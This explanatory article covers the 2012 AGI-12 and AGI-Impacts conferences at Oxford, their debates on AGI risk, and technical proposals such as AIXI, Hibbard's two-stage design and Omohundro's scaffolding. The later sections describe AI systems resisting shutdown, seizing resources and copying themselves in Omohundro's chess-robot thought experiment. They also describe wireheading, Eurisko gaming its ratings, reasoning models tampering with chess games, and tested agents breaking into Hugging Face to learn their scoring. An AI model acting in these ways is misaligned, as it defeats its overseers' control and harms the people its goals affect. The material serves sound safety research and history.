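# Winter Intelligence 2012: the AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts conferences at Oxford

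## What was Winter Intelligence 2012, and who met there?

Winter Intelligence 2012 was the joint name of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held at St Anne's College, Oxford, in December 2012. An AGI is a machine that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level. The fifth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12) ran from 8 to 11 December and was for people trying to build such machines. The conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-Impacts), on 10 and 11 December, was for people asking what would happen if these machines were built. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, hosted both.

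### Two communities

In 2012 very few people in AI worked on general intelligence. Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, edited the journal issue that came out of AGI-Impacts. In his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller 2014), he wrote that nearly all current work was on specialised technology. A minority, he wrote, wanted to go back to the aim of the 1955 proposal that launched AI research, and believed that existing approaches were in principle good enough to reach human level in the foreseeable future. The AGI-12 organisers gave the same history in their announcement, *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (PhilEvents 2012), writing that the field had set out to make thinking machines, found it too hard, and retreated for decades into "narrow AI".

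Ben Goertzel, chairman of Novamente, had founded the conference series and was building a system called OpenCog. Pei Wang of Temple University edited the field's journal. The speakers at AGI-12 came from established organizations such as IBM, Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University, and from very small ventures.

The people who studied the dangers worked mainly at two organizations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years. The *FHI Final Report* describes a group of philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and was less academic. Researchers at both worried chiefly about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains.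 They could worry about it without believing that Goertzel or Wang was close to success. Müller compares their position to that of a passenger who learns that a plane has a 3% chance of crashing, which is reason enough to get off.

Their arguments often use two terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history or outcome, and an agent tries to make that number as high as possible. An instrumental action is one that an agent takes because it helps with some further goal; the standard examples are acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Both programmes also included whole brain emulation, a separate route to general intelligence that involves running a detailed software copy of a particular brain.

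### The disagreement before Oxford

Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, spent part of 2012 debating AGI researchers in writing and publishing the results. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a list of points on which the two agreed. They thought AGI was likely this century and would transform the world. They considered it a potential existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future), but thought it could also be the best thing ever to happen to us. They also agreed that getting a good result would take careful effort and that humanity was unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. Wang accepted the list too, depending on what "AGI" meant. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), so did Bill Hibbard, who would present two papers on safety at AGI-12.

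Goertzel rejected the stronger claim that an AGI not based on a rigorous theory of friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone. He called this the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea" and wrote that he had asked for the argument many times but had never received a good one. He recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University at which Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, argued that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds would have effectively no chance of being friendly. Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others meant to give a machine a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon then retreated to saying that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high.

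Muehlhauser publicly acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction.

They still disagreed sharply about goals. Muehlhauser asked Goertzel to imagine a machine of vastly superhuman ability whose utility function is highest when every molecule has the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought the machine would not change its utility function. Goertzel doubted that such a machine was possible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real intelligent system would run partly on implicit processes and would tend to drift away from goals like that one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the Institute had none for its side either.

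Muehlhauser and Goertzel made the dispute more precise in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, where they discussed Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will". Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel replied that this possibility was irrelevant because intelligence and goals depend on each other in practice. Bostrom also held that certain instrumental goals help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel agreed that these goals would be widely useful, but denied that the machines people actually build would therefore adopt them, unless something like natural selection had produced those machines. Muehlhauser answered that an intelligent system makes plans instead of following fixed rules. If its designers hard-wire a ban on, say, gathering resources,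 a superhuman planner will treat the ban as an obstacle to its goals and look for a way around it.

Muehlhauser asked Wang (2012) whether the world should speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research so that safe AGI comes first. Wang said no, for four reasons. First, the proposal rested on a speculative idea of AGI that most researchers in the field did not share. Second, only actual AI research could show which kind of AGI was possible, and banning research because of imaginary risks would also do harm. Third, an intelligent system adapts, so Wang expected its friendliness to come mainly from education. He thought people could no more design a safe AI than tell parents to have only babies who will never commit crimes. Fourth, he thought Yudkowsky's "friendly AI" programme had serious conceptual problems that the AGI community had not bothered to criticise.

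Muehlhauser asked whether, by the same reasoning, mankind should vigorously pursue research on making bird flu deadlier, on the grounds that more research brings more safety. Wang did not respond to the comparison. He said nobody yet had the evidence or the argument to ask others to slow down. He expected to learn how to educate an AGI by working with "baby AGIs", and he thought it impossible to make one safe without knowing how to build it. Muehlhauser pointed to a list of open safety problems, such as finding out what humans want. Most of them could be studied without a working AGI.

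Goertzel's point about random minds is a good reply to the argument Salamon gave in class. It is a much weaker reply to Bostrom's, which concerns what a capable planner will do however it came about. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a real AGI would be a planner with stable final goals, and in 2012 nobody had a system that could settle the matter. Wang held that experience keeps changing a machine's goals and that designers can never fully control its experience. As he acknowledged, this means they cannot guarantee its safety, which seems at least as good a reason for going slowly as for pressing on.

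Goertzel suspected that the Singularity Institute's reasoning rested mostly on intuition. With the institute, he wrote, "the strings of reason are pulled by the puppet-master of intuition". He acknowledged his own strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly.

### How the two conferences came together

The AGI community approached the risk researchers, and Müller thanks it for its openness to questions of security, "as shown by the fact that they initiated this connection". FHI already had a suitable format for the event, having run an earlier Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. PhilEvents' announcement, *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* (2012), presents AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts as a single "Multi-Conference", while the Oxford Martin School's notice, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), calls AGI-Impacts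 the second part of AGI-12.

Müller and Bostrom organised the academic side of AGI-Impacts, with help from Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg of FHI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side. Goertzel (2015) described a larger role for himself than these credits suggest, writing in a review of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* that he and Bostrom had "co-organized" AGI-Impacts. He may have been referring to the joining of the two meetings, which he also advertised together on the AGI mailing list.

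The conferences had several funders. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the volume of AGI-12 papers, Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) thank FHI, Kurzweil AI, Novamente and an individual, Rick Schwall. For AGI-Impacts, Müller thanks a European research network on cognitive systems and robotics and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens, while the PhilEvents announcement lists AISB, a British AI society, and AGI itself. Anyone who registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts free. Two and a half weeks before the opening, Sandberg (2012) was still looking for helpers. *Volunteers for AGI12?* offered them free talks, lunches and the company of "AI researchers, philosophers, Singularity Institute folks, FHI folks".

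### The four days

The timetable listed keynotes and talks on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind, for Saturday 8 December. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, was to speak on creativity, and Angelo Cangelosi of Plymouth University on robots that develop from sensing and moving towards using symbols. For Sunday it listed mathematical models of intelligence, more architectures and a session on "conceptual and contextual issues" that included Hibbard's safety papers. Each contributed talk lasted fifteen minutes, and each session ended with a long panel discussion with the speakers.

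On Monday and Tuesday, AGI-12 continued in the mornings and AGI-Impacts began after lunch, so people could attend both. Monday morning had tutorials, one by the philosopher Aaron Sloman and another on a cognitive architecture called CHREST. Tuesday morning had a session on neuroscience.

Two of the Saturday keynotes showed the two sides of the year's argument. David Hanson, who makes realistic humanoid robots, spoke in the morning on "Open source genius machines who care", with a subtitle about growing friendly AGI with the help of "Lovable Characters". Bostrom followed after lunch with "The Superintelligence Control Problem", on how people could keep control of a machine far more capable than they are. Hanson's title fits the hope of Goertzel and Wang that a machine will become good through its dealings with people. Bostrom had argued in "The Superintelligent Will" that an agent has a reason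 to keep its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If he is right, a loving upbringing may not change a machine whose goals are already fixed.

Late on Tuesday morning Goertzel and Joscha Bach, of the Humboldt University of Berlin, were to lead an hour's discussion of a roadmap for the field. Both had just co-written an article for *AI Magazine* on the landscape of human-level AGI. The announced questions were how far people with different approaches could agree on a common path of development and a common way of measuring progress, and what tools would help. Agreement was going to be difficult, because researchers disagreed even about whether the field's best-known theoretical model, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, AIXI, counted as intelligent. Wang had told Muehlhauser in April that by his definition it was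 not intelligent at all, and that his own system, NARS, had almost nothing in common with it. The announced questions did not mention safety, although the second AGI-Impacts session was due to start an hour and a half after the discussion ended.

### How far they really met

Müller puts attendance at the main AGI meeting at about 150 and writes that the "vast majority" of them also came to AGI-Impacts. In their paper on a survey of participants, he and Bostrom give a total of 111 for the two conferences, including 7 who came only for AGI-Impacts. The totals conflict, but if the figure of 7 is right, the audience for the risk talks consisted almost entirely of people who had signed up to hear about building AGI, which is unusual for a conference on the dangers of a technology. Their attendance does not show that they were persuaded, since admission was free and the talks were in the same college.

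Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute sat on the AGI-12 programme committee, and the institute offered a $1,000 prize for the best safety paper at either conference. Daniel Dewey of FHI helped run AGI-Impacts and also had a paper in AGI-12's session on mathematical formalisms. The AGI-12 volume leaves out the AGI-Impacts papers, which were published separately.

Goertzel's views did not change much. In 2015 he recalled talking with Bostrom face to face when they organised the conference, and he called both Bostrom and Yudkowsky valuable commentators. But he still thought they presented arguments that disaster was possible as if they showed it was likely, which is close to what he had told Muehlhauser three years earlier. Muehlhauser and Goertzel spoke again after the Singularity Institute became MIRI, this time about how Goertzel had helped to create an academic field, because MIRI now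 hoped to create one for friendly AI.

The conferences soon separated. AGI-13, the first of its series in Asia, met in Beijing from 31 July to 3 August 2013 (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013, *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*). FHI was busy starting new projects and held no Winter Intelligence conference that year. It expected to keep to one every two years. FHI closed in 2024.

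## What did the AGI-12 papers propose, and how did they treat safety?

The AGI-12 papers fill volume 7716 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence. Bach and colleagues write in the preface that they accepted 34 of 80 submissions, and the publisher gives the same figure, plus four keynotes. But the entry *AGI 2012* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 38 contributed papers. The editors probably left out the special session on neuroscience, since the PhilEvents timetable lists 34 papers in the six regular sessions and four more in that one.

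Only two of the 38 titles are explicitly about safety, and both papers are by Bill Hibbard. Most of the other titles are about how to build or define an AGI.

### Architectures and brains

The three sessions on cognitive architectures had sixteen papers. Bach presented MicroPsi 2, a new version of his framework, and Goertzel had three papers, on perception, language and pattern-finding. Paul Rosenbloom of the University of Southern California, who had earlier helped lead Soar, one of the longest-running cognitive architecture projects, had two papers on an architecture called Sigma. An interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, describes Sigma as an attempt at a unified system based on graphical models, networks that represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Rosenbloom's paper on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in Sigma won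 the Kurzweil Award for Best AGI Paper, according to the publication list in USC ICT's *Cognitive Architecture*.

Helgi Helgason, Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson argued that an AGI must have an attention mechanism to decide what to process, and they proposed a general design for one. Many designs, they wrote, assume infinite computing resources, while real tasks have deadlines and any moderately complex environment supplies far more information than a machine can process in time. The paper shared the Kurzweil Award for Best AGI Idea with one other paper, according to an announcement by IIIM (2012), the Icelandic institute that Thórisson managed. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring also received that award in 2012, so the other winner was presumably one of their two papers.

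The neuroscience papers were closer to whole brain emulation. Randal Koene's, for instance, was on the challenges of "system identification" in neural circuitry. System identification means modeling a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. Anyone who wanted to copy a brain into software would have to do this for its circuits.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau called the architectures interesting work with nice ideas but said it was very hard to tell whether such a design would run correctly on its own for several decades. He preferred simple, general designs with a proof of some important property. AIXI was the starting point for people who shared that preference.

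### How AIXI works

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation that includes a reward. The history, h, is the list of all actions and observations so far.

The agent starts without knowing what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations. Each program q gets a starting weight of 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits. The agent thus strongly favors simple explanations: a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The agent discards every program whose output does not match the history, then uses the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights, to calculate the probability of each possible next observation.

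To choose an action, the agent looks ahead. In the notation that Hibbard uses:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max_a v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of a history, which for AIXI is the latest reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first line defines the value of a history as its utility plus the discounted value of the best next action, a. The second defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories that could follow, weighted by the probability ρ of each observation, o. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, receives a new observation and repeats the process.

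Hutter proved that this agent maximises the expected value of its future, but no computer can run it. The agent must consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine whether a given program will ever finish. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a machine built to this definition would compute forever and never act.

Some researchers at AGI-12 wanted to approximate AIXI with methods that a computer can run, and Hutter co-wrote one paper on approximating it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that approximation was a plausible path to AGI, though making it efficient would take a number of neat ideas. He also thought that nobody could seriously tackle AGI without appreciating AIXI, because its one short definition covers learning, planning, curiosity and much else.

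### Putting the agent inside the world

AIXI thinks outside its environment, so nothing in that environment can slow it down, damage its memory or rewrite its code. Orseau and Ring compare this to dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate. An AIXI-like agent can predict that a falling anvil will crush its body, because its sensors and limbs are part of the environment, but it cannot represent the anvil hitting its brain. Orseau and Ring considered this dangerous in practice, because an agent that does not recognise that something might alter its computer or memory may take very large risks.

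Orseau and Ring rebuilt the definition of intelligence in stages. Shane Legg had already turned AIXI into a measure of intelligence by scoring any agent on its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Stuart Russell had defined the best agent as the best program that a particular computer can run in the time available. Orseau and Ring combined the two to describe an agent with limited time and memory. Next, they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can read and change them. Finally, they made the environment carry out the agent's computation as well.

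After these changes, the equation no longer has a separate series of actions and observations. The only choice left is which string of bits, up to some maximum length, a programmer should put into the world at the beginning to maximize the expected utility of everything that follows. The laws of the environment determine what happens after that.

Their example uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a square patch of cells, and one pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting patch is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and a big enough patch may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge gliders. The utility function need not appear inside the patch. The patch may drift across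 the grid or merge with its surroundings, making it unclear where the agent ends.

They also noted that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it zero reward, while giving all other agents the maximum. This result does not hold for agents outside the environment.

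The new equation is no easier to solve than the old one. It needs a description of how the universe behaves, which Orseau and Ring admit people greatly lack. They also accept that their framework may be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the loop of acting and observing that makes an agent easy to reason about. When critics complained that the framework was too hard to use, Orseau answered, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". That seems fair for a definition, but the paper identifies what the usual models leave out without explaining what a builder should do about it.

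### Uncertainty about logic

Abram Demski, also of the University of Southern California, addressed a different gap in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). The programs in an AIXI-style mixture output their predictions one bit at a time, in order, which Demski argues suits logic badly. Someone who accepts a set of axioms should give probability 1 to everything that follows from them and 0 to whatever contradicts them. A program can list the consequences as it finds proofs, but not in a convenient order. In general, no program can go through all sentences in order and decide whether each one follows from the axioms.

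Demski's replacement builds a random theory one sentence at a time. It picks a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−length), and labels it true. It then keeps picking sentences the same way, excluding any that contradict the earlier picks or already follow from them. A sentence's probability is the chance that this process makes it true. These probabilities are logically consistent because the process never accepts a contradiction. A computer can only approach them gradually, and there seems to be no fast way to do so.

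A later series of posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, presents a modified version of the idea, developed with Demski and Benja Fallenstein, that samples Turing machines (simple idealised computers). Garrabrant and four co-authors addressed the same problem in the better-known *Logical Induction* (2016). They associate each sentence with a stock that pays a dollar per share if the sentence is true, and they read the market price as a probability. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* explains that the result is a computable algorithm that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and refines it over time. Such an algorithm can give sensible odds on a mathematical claim before anyone has proved or refuted it.

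### Self-delusion

At the previous year's conference, Ring and Orseau had argued that reward-seeking agents will delude themselves. AIXI's utility comes from a number in its observations. If AIXI can alter its inputs to keep this number at the maximum, it will, and what happens in the world will no longer affect its utility.

Orseau proposed avoiding the problem with an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward. He told Muehlhauser that an agent can fake a reward but not new knowledge, since it already knows whatever it would plant. The 2011 version was suited only to worlds without randomness. In other worlds, it might mistake noise for information and watch static on a television forever. Orseau was finishing a corrected version with Hutter and Tor Lattimore in 2013. But even a perfect knowledge-seeker would have no reason to care about people, which limits its use as an answer to the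 safety problem.

Hibbard kept the utility function but made it depend on the state the world is probably in, which the agent works out from its history. An agent that blinds itself becomes less sure of that state, which lowers its expected utility. Hibbard notes that this applies only where the world has some randomness. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would lose nothing by blinding itself.

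### Hibbard's two-stage design

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard addressed the instrumental actions that Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom had warned about. He disliked calling them "drives" or "goals". He argued that the utility function is the agent's entire motivation, so such actions should be judged by whether they raise that function. If the function rises with human health and well-being, the agent has no reason to take resources that people need.

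Such a function is hard to write because people cannot state their own values accurately. Hibbard compared this to machine translation, where statistical learning from large samples of real language had worked better than rules written by expert linguists, and concluded that a machine should learn human values from people. But learning them well takes a powerful AI, which is not safe until it has learned them. Hibbard proposed using two agents, one that only learns and another that acts on what the first has learned.

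The first agent looks for a single program that best explains everything observed so far. Where AIXI keeps a mixture of all the programs that fit, this agent picks the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in the history. The second factor penalises length, dividing the weight by 4 for each extra bit. Hibbard uses 4 where AIXI uses 2 because his programs can be any string of bits. There are 2^n strings of length n, so if each had a weight of 2^(−n), the weights for every length would add up to 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. With a weight of 4^(−n) each, the total is no more than 1.

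His example has three steps, in which the agent observes 1, then 0, then 1. Suppose a program produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Its rival is a lookup table that simply lists the three observations and so produces them with certainty. Hibbard does not assign lengths, but if the random program is 10 bits long, the comparison comes out like this:

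| Program | Assumed length | Probability of the history | Score, after dividing out 4^(−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 10 bits | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Lookup table | 12 bits | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Lookup table | 11 bits | 1 | 0.25 |

The random program scores higher than the 12-bit table but lower than the 11-bit one. Three observations are too few to distinguish clearly between a pattern and a list. Over a long history from such a source, the random program's probability is multiplied by about 0.61 per observation on average. If the table needs one more bit for each new observation, its score is multiplied by 0.25 each time, so it soon falls below the random program's.

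Hibbard also uses the lookup table to prove that the search ends. Some table n bits long always reproduces the history perfectly and scores 4^(−n). Every longer program scores less, so the agent only has to check the finite number of programs with n bits or fewer.

To learn about human values, the agent needs a history in which something talks to people and sees how they respond. Hibbard did not want the learning agent to do this, so he used many safe, roughly human-level "surrogate" AIs. The learning agent watches for a period set by its designers, then reports its model. Hibbard proved that it reports accurately and takes no other action. The history is complete before the calculation begins, so nothing in the report can change the quantity the agent maximises, and the agent makes no predictions about what people will do with the report.

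The second agent acts in the world. It judges a possible future by having a model of each person rate it from 0 to 1. Hibbard saw that if the agent used the ratings people would give in that future, it could raise its score by changing the people. If someone today would rate a future at 0.2, the agent could alter her until she loved it and rated it at 1. Hibbard therefore has the agent consult the model of the person as she was before the agent began to act, and show her an interactive picture of the future. She still rates it at 0.2, so the agent gains nothing by altering her. He also fixes the list of people at the start, so that the agent cannot raise its score by creating new humans who are easy to please.

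The agent then passes each rating through a curve that rises steeply at the bottom and flattens towards the top, and averages the results. This favours the people who are worst off. If the curve is ln(1 + x), for instance, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.087 to the total before averaging, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.054.

### Does the design work?

The proof about the first agent is correct within its limits, but the proposal also depends heavily on the surrogates. They have to be safe, about as capable as humans and able to converse with everyone, and Hibbard does not explain how to build them. The argument is not quite circular, because it assumes a safe human-level machine rather than a safe superhuman one, but that was still a very large assumption in 2012.

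The proof also treats the first agent purely as a calculation, a simplification that Orseau and Ring objected to in the same volume. A real machine running the search would use electricity and memory, and people could tamper with it. No one could run the search as Hibbard describes it, because the number of candidate programs doubles with each additional bit of length, and the lookup table that sets the limit would have to contain everything the agent had observed about humanity. He acknowledged that someone still needed to find a feasible version.

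Hibbard writes that he has no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He argues more narrowly that none of its unintended instrumental actions will cause extinction, because every sane human gives extinction almost the lowest possible value and so the agent will too. Muehlhauser had disputed the premise in their dialogue that summer, pointing out that some people would prefer a painless end of humanity to continued suffering, and that there are many terrible futures in which everyone survives. Hibbard's design has an answer to the second objection, since present-day people would presumably give those futures low ratings too. But this works only if they can see from the picture what is wrong, and Hibbard concedes that they would be looking at a future instead of living in it.

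The conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true. The agent maximises an average over possible outcomes, and the ratings cannot go below 0, so it may risk extinction even if extinction gets the worst possible rating. For example, a plan might raise everyone's rating from 0.5 to 0.6 but have a 1% chance of killing them all. Without the curve and the discounting, the plan scores 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, so the agent prefers it to leaving things at 0.5.

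Hibbard thought the second agent should relearn human values from time to time as people change, and he recognised that this carried risks. Earlier proofs that an agent will not change its utility function do not cover a design that replaces the function on a schedule.

The Singularity Institute gave the paper its $1,000 Turing Prize at the conference. According to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the prize was for work that both makes technical progress on the problem and draws attention to it. Hibbard became a research associate of the institute during AGI-12, after writing both papers. His debate with Muehlhauser partly inspired them, according to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page*. Despite its gaps, the paper gave critics definitions and proofs to examine, which most of that year's arguments on either side lacked.

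### Competition, simulation and Stuart Russell

Hibbard cared most about whether the utility function would be democratic or would serve only a few people, and did not think unintended behaviour was the main danger. He ends the prize paper by arguing that AI above human level will probably be a tool in military and economic competition, and so will have motives that set it against some people. He told Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, that he expected a large organisation such as IBM, Google or the US military research agency DARPA to build the machine. His two-stage design does nothing to make such an organisation count everybody's ratings.

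His second paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes that designers test an AI in a simulated world before using it. The first-stage agent supplies the model of the world, and the proposed AI acts inside it up to a fixed end date. The designers then explore the result with a tool like Google Earth and compute statistics such as future health and wealth. They may look only after the simulation has finished, because an AI that knew they were watching might offer them a bribe to change its simulated world. Hibbard thought the greatest risk was that users might be tempted to let the system act for them in the real world.

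Seven years later, Hibbard felt vindicated by Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should begin uncertain about what they are, and that it should learn about them mainly from human behaviour. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) matched each principle to a part of his own paper, which he said people had largely forgotten. He also found in Russell's book the idea of showing people possible futures and asking what they think of them. He acknowledged as a weakness that his own work had not mentioned existing research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

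The resemblance is real, though Hibbard overstates it on one point. Russell advises giving some probability, however small, to any logically possible preferences, and Hibbard writes that his agent does this. But his first agent keeps only the most probable program. That program can contain some randomness about what people want, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it gives every possibility some probability. If the best-scoring model of humanity gives a high probability to the wrong values for somebody, the second agent will act on the mistake at least until it next relearns.

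## What dangers and remedies did AGI-Impacts discuss?

AGI-Impacts received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. In one of the two keynotes, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that security has to become a wider discipline concerned with building and keeping trust, which many actors, including states, undermine. In the other, Steve Omohundro, who had presented a paper on "basic AI drives" at the first AGI conference in 2008, spoke about machines that act on their own.

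Müller then edited a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in 2014 with nine papers: Omohundro's keynote and eight of the eleven accepted submissions. The others either missed the deadline or were rejected in a further review by Müller, who also checked the manuscripts with plagiarism software. He explains in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that he dropped "impacts" from the title because most submissions were about risks. He also noticed that none of the nine papers used the word "singularity" for the future of AI. Müller thought the word was becoming the trademark of an ideology and blamed predictions like Ray Kurzweil's, though Kurzweil AI had helped to fund AGI-12.

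Two of the nine papers were about prediction. Most of the rest described a danger, a remedy or both.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, uses the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles that cost $50,000 apiece, while the incoming missile may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The control system therefore has to weigh the expected harm against the expected cost. Economists have shown that if an agent makes such trade-offs consistently, it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Designers will push their machines towards behaving this way because they want important decisions made well.

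Suppose a robot's utility function rewards only winning as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If a roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill her, since nothing in the function counts against murder. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It would also have a reason to copy itself, so that the copies could keep winning if it were destroyed.

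Nobody put these behaviours into the robot. Omohundro calls them drives, meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

The argument assumes that the chess robot's goal has no end date or ceiling, so another year of operation or another computer is always worth something. A robot told to win one game this afternoon would gain very little from robbing a bank. The argument also assumes that the robot is competent enough to benefit from crime. Omohundro addresses this second assumption by discussing limits on computation. Finding the best plan by brute force takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps, where N is the number of time steps, S the number of possible inputs and A the number of possible actions. With ten of each, that is 10^21 steps. Real machines must therefore approximate, and weak ones may be unable to act on their drives. But he thinks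 they would still have a reason to gather the resources to do so later.

He allows some exceptions to the rule that machines protect their goals. For example, a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might prefer altered goals to destruction. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives such cases more weight. If other agents can partly see a machine's utility function and adjust their behaviour to it, the machine may do better by changing the function, for instance to make its promises and threats believable.

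In 2012 all of this was a thought experiment, but researchers have since told AI systems to win at chess. Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, set language models against a strong chess engine and found that some of the newer reasoning models often tampered with the game instead of playing it. As Omohundro predicted, they used harmful means to pursue a harmless-looking goal. His robot's goal, however, is to really win, while the tampering only produced something that counted as a win.

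The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is closer to Omohundro's prediction. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and Omohundro had listed break-ins among the ways machines would get useful information. Neither case is much evidence about self-protection or the open-ended pursuit of resources, and nobody had written a simple utility function into these systems. But both cases support the claim that an ordinary goal can lead a machine to use harmful means, which Goertzel and others had found the least convincing step for machines that people would really build.

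### Building safe machines in stages

Omohundro modeled his remedy on the way masons build stone arches. A half-built arch is unstable, so masons support it with a wooden form until it can stand on its own. "Safe-AI Scaffolding" likewise begins with useful but severely restricted machines. Their designers prove mathematically that each machine runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that preserve these limits. People then use these machines to model human values and to construct safety proofs for a more powerful and less restricted generation.

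Omohundro (2012), in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, warned that proofs that a machine will stay within its limits are "only as good as the models" behind them. A proof about a program can miss a flaw in the hardware it runs on. He cited researchers who showed that one virtual machine could extract a secret key from another, apparently separate one on the same computer. A cosmic ray can also flip a bit in memory. Worse, a machine with a reason to escape its limits would look for places where the model is wrong. Omohundro therefore wanted both an external proof that the limits hold and a utility function that gives the machine no reason to break them.

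The early stages look feasible because a designer can state exactly the conditions under which a machine must shut down. The later stages require proofs that a machine serves human values, which are impossible without a precise definition of what that means. Omohundro hoped that the early machines and research in positive psychology would help produce one.

Omohundro expected military and commercial competition to push designers towards autonomous machines. The same competition gives builders a reason to skip the scaffolding. He thought safe systems would need more resources than harmful ones just to keep up with them. His answer was to catch harmful systems early because, like forest fires, they are easy to put out at first and very hard to contain later. He recognised that this suggests pervasive surveillance, and hoped that intelligent systems could watch for precisely defined dangers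 while keeping everything else private.

### Shortcuts to a high score

The rigged chess games are an example of what Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, calls wireheading. A machine wireheads when it raises its score directly instead of doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. The self-delusion that Ring and Orseau described is one way of doing this. The term wireheading comes from James Olds and Peter Milner's experiments in the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains pressed a lever for stimulation without rest, lost interest in food and water, and died.

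In 2013 Yampolskiy could find only two examples in real machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s and that could rewrite its own rules. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had come to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and the surest way to avoid errors was to do nothing. Another time, a rule appeared that did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which soon gave it a very high rating too.

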